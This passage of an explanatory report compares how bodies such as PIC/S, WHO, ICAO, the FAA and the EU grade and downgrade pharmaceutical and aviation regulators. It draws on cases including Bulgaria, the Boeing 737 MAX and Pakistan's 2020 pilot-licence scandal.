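- **Indonesia** had been due for a visit in 2020, and PIC/S now expected it in 2024.
- **Japan and South Korea** had audit teams by November and expected visits in 2024.
- **The United States** had its visit moved from October 2023 to April 2024.
- **South Africa** still had no date.

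South Africa's reassessment was already planned for 2019, according to Pink Sheet's *PIC/S Considers New System For Monitoring Compliance By Members* (2019). The pandemic caused part of the delay, but the South African authority also asked for postponements, and the lead assessor stepped down in 2022. South Africa stayed a member throughout. PIC/S membership, like ICAO's scores, does not expire when the next assessment is overdue.

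Pink Sheet also reported that PIC/S planned to discuss annual reports in which members would show that they still met the requirements. Such reports could reveal a loss of staff years before the next visit, although the authority with the problem would be the one reporting it. It is unclear whether PIC/S ever introduced them, as its description of its compliance work in 2023 doesn't mention any.

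### What PIC/S can do when a member fails

Under the 2019 rules, the PIC/S committee, on which every member sits, can suspend an authority that no longer meets the requirements. The suspension lasts for a set period, during which the authority should correct its failings. If it doesn't, the committee can expel it immediately, but only if all the other members agree. The same penalties apply to members that stop attending meetings or paying their share.

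The unanimity rule makes it hard for a group of members to expel a rival for political reasons. It also lets one friendly authority protect a member that all the others have stopped trusting. PIC/S adopted new rules on 2 November 2026. Its summary of the main changes covers training, finances, governance and types of membership, but doesn't mention suspension or expulsion.

PIC/S does not seem to have expelled any member in recent years. It had 56 members at the end of 2023 and counted Jordan as its 57th in January 2026, so an expulsion in between is unlikely. Its account of compliance work in 2023 mentions no suspensions. Suspensions in other years are harder to rule out, because a suspended authority might still count as a member. The annual report does describe the monitoring of corrections, so PIC/S probably prefers to help a weak member improve.

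### How Bulgaria rebuilt its inspectorate

The Bulgarian Drug Agency completed its application to PIC/S in August 2018. The EU had also recently audited the agency, in 2018 according to PIC/S's announcement or 2017 according to its annual report. After the audit, Bulgaria set up a new system for its inspectorate. PIC/S's accounts do not describe the auditors' findings, but a change of that size suggests the problems went beyond minor paperwork.

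PIC/S used the EU's audit report to shorten its own assessment. The pandemic delayed the visit until 20–24 February 2023, when assessors for PIC/S, the EU and Canada went together. They recommended admitting Bulgaria, the members agreed in May, and it joined on 1 July. The decision that the new inspectorate was good enough came about five years after the audit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted Bulgaria much earlier. By July 2019 it had judged every EU country's human-medicine inspectorate capable. The two bodies did not necessarily disagree, since Bulgaria may have fixed its most important problems by 2019 and then waited for a visit.

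Bulgaria's reform was a success for auditing, but it is weaker evidence about downgrades. Bulgaria was not yet a member, so PIC/S had no grade to lower, and the prospect of joining gave the country a reason to reform. Existing members no longer have that incentive. The main threat against them is suspension, which PIC/S seems to use rarely, if at all.

### The EU–US agreement on inspections

The EU and the United States have gone further than PIC/S by agreeing to recognise each other's factory inspections. Their current arrangement took effect in November 2017 and amends one from 1998. Under the text published by the European Union (2017), recognition depends on an assessment, in which the EU judges whether the American authority is equivalent to its own and the United States judges whether European authorities are "capable".

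The FDA assesses each EU country's drug inspectorate separately because the countries share the same basic rules for inspectorates but have some discretion in applying them. It finished the assessments for human medicines on 11 July 2019.

Recognition also depends on the type of product. The FDA had accepted only 16 EU authorities for veterinary medicines by 30 May 2023, and finished accepting the rest on 29 May 2026, according to *EMA publishes updated Q&A on EU-US MRA*. For several years, some European authorities had FDA recognition for human medicines but not for veterinary ones. Human vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma and products still in clinical trials remained outside the agreement in June 2026, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* states that the agency's findings of capability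 apply to routine surveillance inspections.

These limits let the two sides begin with products they were comfortable with and add others after further assessment. But the EU now accepts the FDA's inspections of factories even outside the United States, as GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* reports. If the FDA's inspections became less thorough, European patients could be exposed to poorly made medicines from countries that are not part of the agreement.

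Either side can suspend its recognition of an individual authority without ending the whole agreement. The trade article *MRA* notes that both sides can still carry out their own inspections in certain cases. A regulator with doubts can therefore inspect the factory first to see whether they are justified, without having to make the kind of accusation against the foreign authority that the court required in the DC-10 case.

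### Why WHO stopped relying on club membership

International agencies that buy medicines for poorer countries need to know which regulators' approvals to trust. For years they looked for approval by a "stringent regulatory authority". The idea had been in use since 2003, and the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, published a definition in 2008. That definition depended on membership of the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, which develops technical guidelines for medicines. An interim definition in 2017 covered only authorities that were members before 23 October 2015.

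Membership was easy to check, but it was poor evidence that an authority did its job well. The 2015 cut-off also meant that an authority that improved later could not become "stringent", while one that declined kept the label. WHO wanted a more transparent and equitable measure based on performance, so it replaced the label with the status of WHO Listed Authority (WLA).

### Maturity levels and performance

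WHO first assesses a regulator's resources, processes and outputs with its Global Benchmarking Tool, and gives the regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4.

| Level | What the regulatory system is like | What this means for listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements exist | Not eligible |
| 2 | It is still developing and performs essential functions only partly | Not eligible |
| 3 | It is stable, works well and is integrated | Eligible, if this is the overall level |
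| 4 | It performs at an advanced level and keeps improving | Required for the functions and products in the listing |

WHO estimated in 2025 that two-thirds of national regulators were below level 3. For most of them, the realistic way to get safe medicines is to rely partly on others' assessments.

To be listed, an authority must reach the required level and then pass a separate WHO evaluation of whether it performs consistently over time and follows international standards. As in aviation, a regulator can have good procedures on paper and apply them carelessly.

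The authority also needs a record of doing the work itself. It may use other regulators' assessments in a targeted way, but it can't qualify for a function that it leaves entirely to them.

The process starts only when a government, or a regional body for a regional system, asks for it. WHO and the authority then agree on a plan for the evaluation. The evaluation can use evidence from earlier audits to save time. WHO's advisory group reviews the evaluation report and recommends whether to list the authority.

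A weak regulator can therefore avoid a bad result by never applying. A buyer can infer little from a missing listing, because an unlisted authority may be weak, uninterested or still preparing.

### Listing by function

South Korea's first listing for medicines, in the October 2023 list from WHO (2023), shows how a limited listing works. It named six functions:

- monitoring side effects
- market surveillance
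- licensing companies
- inspections
- laboratory testing
- oversight of clinical trials

The Korean regulator's listing did not cover approving new medicines. Another regulator could use the listing as a reason to rely on a Korean factory inspection, but not on a Korean decision that a new drug worked.

WHO can also list a regional group of regulators as a single system if they work under a common framework that makes them equivalent, as it has done with the European medicines network. The FDA examined the same countries one at a time because it thought national differences mattered. WHO's approach saves a lot of repeated work, and the EU's own audits give WHO some assurance about each member. But WHO's policy does not specify how it would downgrade one national agency within a regional listing.

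### Who is on the list

WHO listed South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland in October 2023. In May 2024 it added 33 authorities (European Pharmaceutical Review, *European authorities recognised for leading medicine regulatory oversight*), including the European network and the US FDA. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom followed in August 2025, bringing the total to 39 agencies (WHO, 2025). WHO published an updated list on 22 December 2025.

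Other authorities have a transitional status that lets buyers keep using their approvals until WHO has evaluated them. This arrangement is due to end on 31 March 2027. The transitional list originally covered 56 countries, according to Devex's *WHO's new scheme to globally recognize regulatory authorities*. The 39 agencies that WHO had listed by August 2025 came from about 37 countries. If all of those countries had been on the transitional list, roughly 20 were still waiting.

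WHO is only beginning the change for medical devices. On 1 July 2026 it published a temporary list of device regulators, based on the authorities it already recognised when assessing devices and on membership of the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, according to RAPS's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*. So WHO is again using membership of an international group as a sign of quality. That is understandable as a stopgap when full evaluations take years, but the temporary list has the same weakness as the old label.

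### Renewal and removal

A first listing lasts five years unless WHO extends it. WHO then decides whether to renew it, and how much it checks depends on the risk. A renewed listing has no expiry date, but WHO monitors the authority continuously, again according to risk.

The five-year limit is stricter than anything in PIC/S because an authority has to qualify again to stay listed. After the first renewal, though, WHO acts only if it notices a problem. This will save money and catch declines sooner than a fixed cycle would if WHO's monitoring is good, but with poor monitoring an authority could stay listed for many years based on old evidence.

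Removal begins with a re-evaluation. If this shows that the authority no longer deserves its listing, WHO, the advisory group and the authority discuss the findings. The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and WHO decides and publishes any removal with its reasons. The advisory group's members must come from different regions and have suitable expertise, which should make it harder for WHO staff or one powerful government to control the outcome.

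WHO does not appear to have delisted any agency. The three rounds of listings add up to the 39 agencies it counted in August 2025, so none had left by then. The listings from October 2023 don't reach their five-year limit until October 2028, and WHO has yet to show that it would refuse to renew a major regulator.

### When a regulator declines between reviews

PIC/S's rules on losing inspectors are stricter for applicants than for members. An applicant has to apply again if most of its inspectors leave. A member that loses most of its inspectors faces no automatic consequence, and PIC/S has only its general power to reassess or suspend it. When an authority merges or splits, the committee examines whether the new body has kept its staff and quality system, and then either reassesses it or invites it to apply for membership.

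PIC/S also relies on being told about problems. Its compliance committee reviews messages from inspectorates that could trigger a reassessment, but an authority with problems has little reason to report them. The EU's programme has a better source of information in the annual updates prepared for the EU's partners in recognition agreements. Its planners review these updates and can bring an audit forward after a major reorganisation or a failure to maintain standards.

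WHO's policy is firmer. Any change that raises enough concern about whether an authority still meets the requirements "will trigger a re-evaluation" focused on the problem. This could be much faster than a full PIC/S reassessment, which usually takes several years from the decision to the final report. But the policy sets no threshold for how many staff an authority must lose before WHO acts and no deadline for WHO to finish, leaving the details to separate guidance.

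A loss of independence is harder to detect than a loss of staff. PIC/S's conflict-of-interest indicators require a written policy and declarations from employees. These may reveal that an inspector owns shares in a drug company, but not that a minister told the agency to leave a factory alone. WHO describes independence as essential to a good regulatory system, but its policy does not specify what political interference would lead to a re-evaluation.

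In both schemes the authority normally keeps its status during the investigation. PIC/S can suspend a member, but its full committee met only twice in 2023. WHO's policy doesn't mention suspension during a re-evaluation. Dangerous products get a faster response. A PIC/S member that discovers a medicine posing an imminent and serious danger must tell the other members immediately.

Other regulators don't have to wait for either scheme, and a well-staffed one can send its own inspectors. Regulators in poorer countries often can't, and they depend most on WHO's list being up to date.

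## Do the grades measure safety, and does politics bend them?

Governments use trust grades on the assumption that a better-graded regulator means safer flights or medicines. Aviation is the best place to test this, because investigators record almost every serious airline accident, while the harm from a badly made medicine can go unnoticed. Most of the research concerns Effective Implementation (EI), the percentage of ICAO's audit questions that a state answers satisfactorily.

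### Do countries with better scores have fewer accidents?

ICAO's staff noticed a link between audit results and safety early on. Donoghue (2010), in *A New Approach*, reported that countries with poor audit results tended to have the worst safety records. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) mentions a correlation between EI and accident rates but gives no figure for its strength. The 2013 edition called the audit results a "leading safety indicator", meaning one that gives warning before accidents happen. To show that, ICAO would need evidence that scores fall before accidents happen, not just that the two are correlated.

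Academic research supports the link between compliance with ICAO standards and safety. Spence (2013), in the master's thesis *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, compared ICAO member states' compliance with deaths in their commercial aviation. States that complied more had lower fatality rates, and the result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, retested the link using negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are usually low but occasionally very high. They found that fatalities were related to compliance, but that fatality rates were also related to a country's GDP and population.

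A statistically significant pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect may still be small, and raising a country's score may not save lives. Rich countries can afford more inspectors, newer aircraft, better airports and better weather forecasting, so they could have high scores and few accidents even if the inspectors made little difference. Spence's results suggest that wealth isn't the whole explanation, though GDP is a crude measure of all these advantages.

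The risk of dying on a flight differs greatly between rich and poor countries. Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight between 2000 and 2007 was about 1 in 14 million in traditional first-world countries and 1 in 2 million in newly rich or newly industrialised ones. In the rest of the developing world it was 1 in 800,000, more than 17 times the first-world risk. Within each group, the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

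A grade would be most useful for comparing countries at a similar level of development, since we can tell which countries are rich without auditors. Eight years of accident data could not reliably separate such countries, which makes the grades hard to validate.

Development doesn't fully explain safety records, however. The Flight Safety Foundation was puzzled that a group of countries close to first-world living standards had safety records much nearer to those of the poorest countries. Weak oversight might be the reason, but so might the way crews behave in the cockpit, because these countries also resembled the poorest ones in surveys of national culture, including how readily people defer to authority.

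### Too few accidents to check a grade

Fatal accidents are too rare to be much use in judging most countries' regulators. The world's airlines averaged one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. At that rate, a country whose airlines make 50,000 flights a year would average one fatal accident every 112 years. If its airlines were five times as dangerous, it would still average only one every 22 years or so.

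Results also depend on which accidents researchers count. In ICAO's figures for 2010, Asia had the lowest regional accident rate, at 3.1 per million departures. But nine of its 24 accidents were fatal, while North America had 35 accidents and no fatal ones. Africa and Oceania had about a million departures each, so one accident changed their rates by about one per million, or about a quarter of the world rate of 4.0.

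There seems to be no comparable published test of the FAA's categories. One would be hard to do now because only four authorities are in Category 2.

The main evidence on the EU Air Safety List comes from the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). It uses inspections of parked aircraft, which are far more common than accidents. A lower inspection score means fewer or less serious faults. The average score for airlines worldwide fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in early 2018. Airlines from listed countries did worse than average, and airlines from countries that later left the list had improved.

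These figures are encouraging but partly circular. The Commission uses bad inspection results as grounds for a ban, so we would expect banned airlines to have bad results. Once banned, they stop flying to Europe and largely drop out of the inspections there. According to the evaluation, other weak airlines also stay away to avoid attracting attention. Both effects would improve the average even if no airline became safer.

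The evidence on reform has a similar problem. The Commission's consultants chose Mozambique, Kazakhstan and Zambia for detailed study partly because all three had been banned and then released. Kazakhstan carried out ambitious reforms, and its officials credited the ban. Seven countries had left the list by June 2018, but several that joined in 2006 were still on it. Country-wide bans covered 16 countries in both April 2019 and June 2026, though the lists differed. Some interviewees also said that a ban raises an airline's insurance costs and cuts its income, which makes safety improvements harder to pay for.

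A stronger study would compare banned countries with similar ones that narrowly escaped a ban. Without such a study, we can say that some governments reformed after a European ban, but not how many would have reformed anyway.

### The FAA's 90% figure

In the Federal Register (2022), the FAA reported that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, but that 90% of rated countries were now in Category 1. It called this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness".

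The two-thirds figure counts authorities that had any failings when the assessors arrived, while the 90% figure counts those that passed after a chance to correct theirs. When the FAA first published its ratings in 1994, 17 of the 30 countries, or 57%, were in the top category. It is therefore fairer to compare 57% with 90%, which is still a large improvement.

But the list no longer contains the same countries, because the FAA removes those whose airlines have stopped serving the American market. Suppose it has rated 100 countries, with 70 in Category 1 and 30 in Category 2. If it then removes 22 inactive countries from Category 2, 70 of the remaining 78 are in Category 1, and the pass rate rises from 70% to about 90% even though no regulator has improved.

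Removing Category 1 countries would move the figure the other way, but Category 2 countries are more likely to become inactive because of the freeze on new services. Countries that join the list also have a strong reason to prepare for their first assessment, which probably raises the pass rate.

The FAA has good reasons for removing old ratings. It argues that an old Category 1 rating gives travellers a false sense of safety and that an old Category 2 rating can seem unfair to the country. But the removals make the list less useful as a measure of progress.

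A better test would follow the original 30 countries, but nearly all of those the FAA rated unacceptable in 1994 have since left the list. The histories of India, Thailand and Mexico are better evidence that the programme works, because they show what each government changed under pressure.

### When ICAO asked the wrong questions

ICAO's scores avoid this problem, since ICAO audits nearly every country and keeps the results. But a group of experts who reviewed the audits before ICAO's 2019 Assembly found that some of the questions had nothing to do with safety oversight. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* cites questions about help for accident victims and their families, pandemics, and the environmental side of aircraft certification. All questions count equally towards EI, so a state could lose as much for neglecting pandemic plans as for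 failing to inspect an airline.

The experts also found questions based only on recommendations or guidance, which states have no duty to follow. Other questions overlapped. For example, 13 covered granting exemptions and eight covered notifying ICAO of differences from its standards. The group advised ICAO to remove irrelevant and repetitive questions, cut the total by 10–20% and then keep it from growing. It also recommended choosing a smaller set of priority questions for shorter audits.

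ICAO appears to have followed much of this advice. It cut its questions by about a fifth, from about 1,000 at the time of the review to 790 in the edition it used from 2022 to 2024. It also introduced the priority questions and began doing narrower audits. The global average barely moved when the questions changed in 2022, so the old questions had probably not distorted the overall results much. They may have mattered more for individual states, since the experts expected some scores to rise and others to fall, depending on which of the discarded questions each state had passed.

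The experts also worried about old scores, and shortening the list doesn't solve that problem. Of ICAO's 46 audits from 2013 to 2017, 27 lowered the state's score, 17 raised it, and the other two were first audits. So when ICAO re-audited a country, it more often found the published score too high than too low. This may not be true of all countries, because ICAO considers risk when choosing which ones to audit. Under its 2022 policy, the FAA treated ICAO audit results more than two years old as having limited value.

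A state can also keep a clean record while its regulator remains weak. When ICAO warned some states of a possible Significant Safety Concern (SSC), they revoked the approvals of the companies involved. That removed the immediate danger, so ICAO had no reason to publish an SSC. But their regulators were no stronger and could repeat the mistake with the next company. The experts recommended that ICAO help such states and monitor them more closely.

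### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a regulator that deserves a high grade can make a disastrous decision, as the FAA did when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The FAA is one of the most trusted aviation authorities, and most countries have accepted its approvals of American aircraft designs with limited checks of their own.

Boeing had given the aircraft a software system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. This practice is legal and long-standing, and it exists because no regulator can employ as many specialists as a large manufacturer. But Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know how much it had changed.

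On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on a fix. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The fleet kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 MCAS contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which killed 157 people.

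China grounded the aircraft the next day. The EU, Britain, Singapore and Australia acted on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after Canada had closed its airspace to it.

The foreign authorities did much the same as the FAA had done to European DC-10s in 1979. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the DC-10 case would make their action legally doubtful, but it was plainly the safer choice.

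That October, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, so the FAA was not solely to blame. But a regulator that delegates work to a company has to be able to notice when the company is hiding something.

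No published trust grade fell. The FAA's categories cover only foreign countries. The European list is meant for unsafe airlines and the authorities that supervise them, and this problem was in an aircraft's design. ICAO's audits do include design certification in countries that build aircraft, but ICAO published no significant safety concern about the United States.

Trust in the FAA still fell. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, insisted on its own review of the 737 MAX and cleared it on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did. It also explicitly allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning, which the FAA had not done. EASA has since examined other Boeing designs more closely, including the larger 777X. In practice, it moved from close to recognition towards reliance, doing more of its own checks.

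It is hard to see who could formally downgrade the FAA. ICAO could publish an SSC, but airlines worldwide fly American aircraft and depend on the FAA's safety instructions for them. A downgrade would cast doubt on thousands of aircraft at once, and few other authorities have the engineers to reassess them. The FAA's 2022 policy, now suspended, included a more limited measure. The FAA would stop accepting a foreign authority's certificates under existing agreements when it told that authority it planned a reassessment. Other governments could in principle do the same to the FAA, but only for new designs. A more realistic check is for a few capable authorities to repeat more of the FAA's work, while smaller countries follow their lead.

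### Do trade and diplomacy affect the grades?

If the most powerful regulator is practically immune, weaker countries may suspect that the grades reflect power as well as safety. Twelve of the 16 countries under a European ban are African. Poor safety may explain this for the region as a whole, though regional figures don't prove that each ban was fair. Africa had a below-average EI in 2012, and its accident rate in 2010 was 16.8 per million departures, about four times the world average.

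The best-documented example of political interference is pressure on the countries imposing a ban. In 2005, before the common European list existed, some member states banned a foreign airline and others did not. The airline flew to the nearest airports still open to it and bused passengers the rest of the way. Airlines from the countries that had imposed the ban then suffered retaliation, according to the European Commission's evaluation. A government that expects retaliation has a reason to overlook a weak foreign regulator. One purpose of the common list was to make European airlines less vulnerable to it.

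The FAA has acknowledged a similar problem. Its 2022 policy would have frozen a country's services as soon as the FAA notified that country of a reassessment, partly to give the public "freedom from external pressures to delay safety oversight responsibilities". The FAA did not identify the pressures, but it consults the State Department before a downgrade, and a foreign government has good reason to ask for more time.

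There is less evidence that governments use downgrades to punish each other in trade disputes. The United States downgraded India and Mexico, both large trading partners, and in 2008 it downgraded Israel, a close ally. When it recently wanted to penalise Mexico for its treatment of American airlines, it withdrew permission for some Mexican services but left the country in Category 1. The EU likewise kept its sanctions on Russia separate from its safety list, which it says rests only on safety grounds, as AirlineRatings' *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* notes. Governments have more direct penalties available, and using a safety grade as one would make later grades less credible.

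Defenders of the schemes also point to their procedures. The FAA publishes the deficiencies that put a country in Category 2, such as a lack of necessary laws. The European criteria are public too, though they leave more room for judgement.

In its first 12 years, the EU Air Safety Committee unanimously approved every proposal the Commission made. Countries with different diplomatic interests may have found the evidence convincing each time, or the Commission may have proposed only what it knew would pass. By 2019, every passenger airline whose first application EASA had refused on safety grounds had ended up on the list, which is partial evidence that the Commission was not shielding favoured airlines from EASA's findings.

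Airlines get at least 10 working days to reply in writing, and by 2019 the Commission had never imposed a ban without first offering the airline a hearing. These steps protect airlines well against undeserved bans, but they don't stop officials from giving a friendly government an undeserved six-month reprieve, and passengers get no hearing on that decision.

In Europe such decisions can also be hard to see. The Commission holds confidential talks with foreign authorities whose oversight may be weakening, and argues that privacy makes those authorities more willing to act. That may well be true, but confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the Commission was equally patient with two equally weak regulators. The Commission could keep the talks private and, once a case is over, still publish the date it first raised its concerns.

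## Can a grade be lowered before an accident?

An audit can trigger a downgrade without a crash, as happened in India and Thailand, though both authorities had been weak for some time by then. Whether a downgrade comes early enough depends on how long it takes to detect the weakness, and some parts of that delay are much easier to shorten than others.

### Where the time goes

Five things happen in order. A regulator's oversight weakens, someone outside notices, assessors examine the regulator, its government answers their findings, and the grade changes. The detection lag is the sum of the waits in between:

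detection lag = time to notice + time to assess + time to hear the state + time to decide

Noticing that an inspectorate is declining probably takes longest, though nobody can measure this well because no one records the day the decline starts. Old assessments are little help. The FAA said in the Federal Register in September 2022 that its information on a country was not reliable two years after an assessment unless the two authorities had dealt with each other over safety since. Such dealings included supervising one of the country's airlines, a codeshare with a US airline, or technical help with known failings. The FAA repeated the point in August 2024 but dropped the two-year figure, which seemed to mean that information without such contact was unreliable at any age.

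Assessors then have to agree on a visit date with the country. European experts planned to visit Iraq in early 2024. Iraq moved the visit to the end of the year and then proposed the second or third quarter of 2025, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3137* (2024). Iraq's aviation authority was critically short of qualified people to inspect helicopters and check airworthiness. The EU was banning only two Iraqi airlines at the time, and the postponements did not change that.

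Giving the country a chance to respond adds months to the process. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA assessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and discussed the results with its aviation authority the following February, before downgrading it. In Mexico's current case, FAA assessors were due at the aviation authority from 10 to 14 August 2026, according to ejecentral's *México enfrenta riesgo de bajar a Categoría 2 en aviación civil* (2026). Mexico has until December to close its open findings, as The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reports, and the final ruling is due in February, about six months after the visit. Mexican airlines may still add US flights in the meantime.

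Mexico is using the time to try to avert a downgrade by giving the authority more money and 100 new staff, according to *FAA-Herabstufung*, an article on the German news site airliners.de. A shorter hearing would give a country less time to fix its regulator, so it is better to speed up the steps before the assessment.

### Pakistan in 2020

On 22 May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Pakistan's Safety Rating*. In June the aviation minister, Ghulam Sarwar Khan, told parliament that about a third of the country's commercial pilots held "dubious" licences. Pakistan grounded 262 of its 860 pilots, including 141 of PIA's 434, according to AirlineRatings' *Banned Airline To Restart European Flights*.

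Foreign authorities then acted quickly. EASA suspended PIA's authorisation to fly to Europe on 30 June, 39 days after the crash. The US Department of Transportation revoked PIA's permission to fly to the United States, ch-aviation reported, and the FAA (2020) put Pakistan in Category 2 on 15 July. No airline was flying scheduled services between the two countries by then, so there were no services for the freeze to apply to. In September ICAO advised Pakistan to stop issuing pilot licences until it had strengthened its licensing system, according to The Express Tribune's *UN aviation agency advises Pakistan to suspend issuance of new pilot licences* (2020). A Pakistani official said the country had issued none since July.

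So the later steps can take weeks when the evidence is public and people have just died, but noticing the problem took longer. EASA later said that the Pakistani authority's ability to certify and oversee airlines "had degraded below acceptable level", in a statement quoted in The News International's *EU safety agency lifts ban on govt airline after four years* (2024). This is very unlikely to have happened in the five weeks after the crash, yet the authorisation EASA gave PIA in May 2016 was still valid when the plane came down. Assessors can find some failings without a crash. For example, EASA also said in its suspension letter, quoted by Dawn, that PIA had not shown that it fully applied a safety management system, the set of procedures an airline uses to find and control its own risks.

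Khan's numbers turned out to be unreliable. Pakistan's aviation authority later cleared 180 of the 262 suspected pilots and found only "minor misconduct" in exams by the other 82, according to The Standard's *U.K. Removes Pakistan from Air Safety List*. The authority had issued the licences it was investigating, so its findings deserve some caution. If it was right, more than two-thirds of the suspicions were false.

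EASA still kept the suspension, for reasons that did not depend on Khan's numbers. European experts who visited in November 2023 found a critical shortage of inspectors to oversee flight operations. A shortage in 2023 doesn't prove there was one in 2020, but a regulator that cannot quickly establish which of its own licences are sound has a serious problem, even if most turn out to be fine.

### The slow way back

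ICAO audited Pakistan from 29 November to 10 December 2021 and then lifted its Significant Safety Concern about pilot licensing. EASA's director called this an important step but would not yet restore PIA's authorisation (Aviación al Día, 2022).

In September 2024 European experts held a two-day meeting with the Pakistani authority. They went through its plan for correcting the failings on the first day and made unplanned remote checks on the second, in areas including flight operations, pilot licensing and airworthiness. The European Commission reports that the authority had ended the shortage of inspectors and secured a budget to recruit and train more, though the new team lacked experience. EASA lifted the suspension on 29 November 2024, after it had lasted four years and five months.

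Those remote checks took one day and no travel, and the authority could not prepare its specific answers in advance. EASA used them to decide whether to restore trust, but they could also show whether a regulator with a good grade deserves it.

Britain lifted its ban on Pakistani airlines on 16 July 2025 (Connor, 2025, *UK lifts five-year ban on Pakistani airlines*). The US has taken longer. An FAA team finished a week-long assessment in Karachi in September 2025 (Arab News, 2025, *Aviation watchdog wraps up Pakistan safety review*), and the Daily Times expected another visit in January 2026 (2025, *Pakistan-US direct flights near restoration for early 2026*). Pakistan is in neither category on the FAA's April 2025 list. The FAA probably removed it for inactivity, since no Pakistani airline was flying to the US.

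### When a delay does no harm

The EU's ban on Air Tanzania took longer than Pakistan's downgrade but exposed fewer people to risk. The airline applied for its European authorisation in August 2023. EASA refused it on 12 April 2024 because of serious failings, including recurrent pilot training that did not reliably cover all emergencies. Within three weeks, the Commission asked Tanzania's regulator for documents about its own work. These arrived in June and showed unclear staffing, missing manuals and safety problems left unresolved for long periods. After a hearing in November, the Commission banned the airline on 13 December.

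Eight months passed between the refusal and the ban. Air Tanzania could not fly to the EU in that time, because a foreign airline needs the authorisation before its first flight. So EASA could safely take the time to be thorough, and the Commission could give the airline and the regulator a proper hearing.

An airline that already has an authorisation, however, can keep flying to Europe while the Commission gathers evidence about its regulator. Surinam Airways has held one since July 2016. The Commission asked Suriname's regulator for documents in September 2023, found serious deficiencies in them, and confirmed these at a meeting in October 2024. The regulator was severely short of staff and lacked many of the procedures needed to certify an airline. In December 2024 the Commission still left Surinam Airways off the list of banned airlines and planned a visit for early 2025. The EU has since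 banned every airline certified in Suriname.

### The FAA's attempt to act on early signs

The FAA's 2022 policy tried to give new flights from doubtful countries something like the European treatment. Its experts already scored Category 1 countries to decide which to reassess. Under the policy they would do so at least once a year and whenever new safety information arrived, using five groups of signals:

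| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Exposure to the US | New or existing flights to the US, codeshares with US airlines |
| Governance and safety culture | Contracting out oversight work, leaving known safety problems unresolved, complaints |
| The FAA's own rating | Time since the last assessment |
| ICAO information | Poor audit results, no action on promised corrections, audit results more than two years old |
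| Other FAA information | Faults found on parked aircraft, complaints from other regulators, problems at FAA-approved companies in the country, questions from Congress |

This was broader than the 2010 scoring, which mostly covered airlines. Some of the published examples, such as contracted-out oversight and unresolved problems, are evidence about the regulator itself. But none directly tracks inspectors leaving or budget cuts, which would be among the earliest signs of decline. A poor ICAO audit could reveal them years later.

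If a country scored badly, the FAA could first raise its concerns informally. If the answers did not satisfy it, the formal process would begin. The bigger change was that restrictions would start before assessors had found anything wrong. Once the FAA had notified an authority of its concerns and chosen it for reassessment, the FAA would hold the country's US flights and codeshares at current levels. It would also stop accepting that authority's approvals under bilateral agreements, in which two countries accept each other's certification of things such as aircraft designs.

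The detection lag would remain, and the grade would change no sooner. But the restrictions that normally follow a downgrade would start as soon as the FAA noticed a problem and told the country, so the country's airlines could no longer add new flights during the months of assessment and discussion.

### Why the FAA suspended it

The policy took effect when it was published on 28 September 2022. The FAA suspended it on 16 August 2024, saying only that it had received "inquiries and questions" that warranted a reassessment and public comment. It did not say who had asked the questions or name any country whose flights it had frozen under the policy.

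Critics could object that the freeze would punish a country for a high risk score, which is not the kind of accusation that the court required in the DC-10 case. The FAA could reply that it was leaving existing flights alone and only withholding new permissions, where a host country has more freedom. That reply is reasonable for flights but weaker for the bilateral agreements, since a country suspected of licensing pilots badly could also have lost American acceptance of its approvals for aircraft equipment.

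Some of the signals were also unfair evidence against a regulator. A country's score could worsen because its airline had opened a route to Miami, or because the FAA had not visited for years. These are good reasons to send assessors, but they don't show that the regulator has done a bad job. Questions from Congress may reflect a real safety concern or a constituent's quarrel with a foreign airline.

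It was unclear whether an informal warning was enough to trigger the freeze. One passage tied the freeze to notice of a reassessment, while another said the restrictions applied from "informal notification" onwards. If a private warning from the FAA could stop an airline's expansion, foreign officials would have good reason to treat it as an accusation and call their lawyers. The policy also set no limit on how long a freeze could last.

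Still, the case for the freeze was stronger than its fate suggests. Under the ordinary rules, the country's airlines can expand while discussions continue, so its government gains by prolonging them. Under a freeze, the government would want a quick answer. The freeze would probably also have reduced the outside pressure for delay that the FAA wanted to escape, because diplomats asking for more time would have been asking for a longer freeze.

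### An asterisk instead

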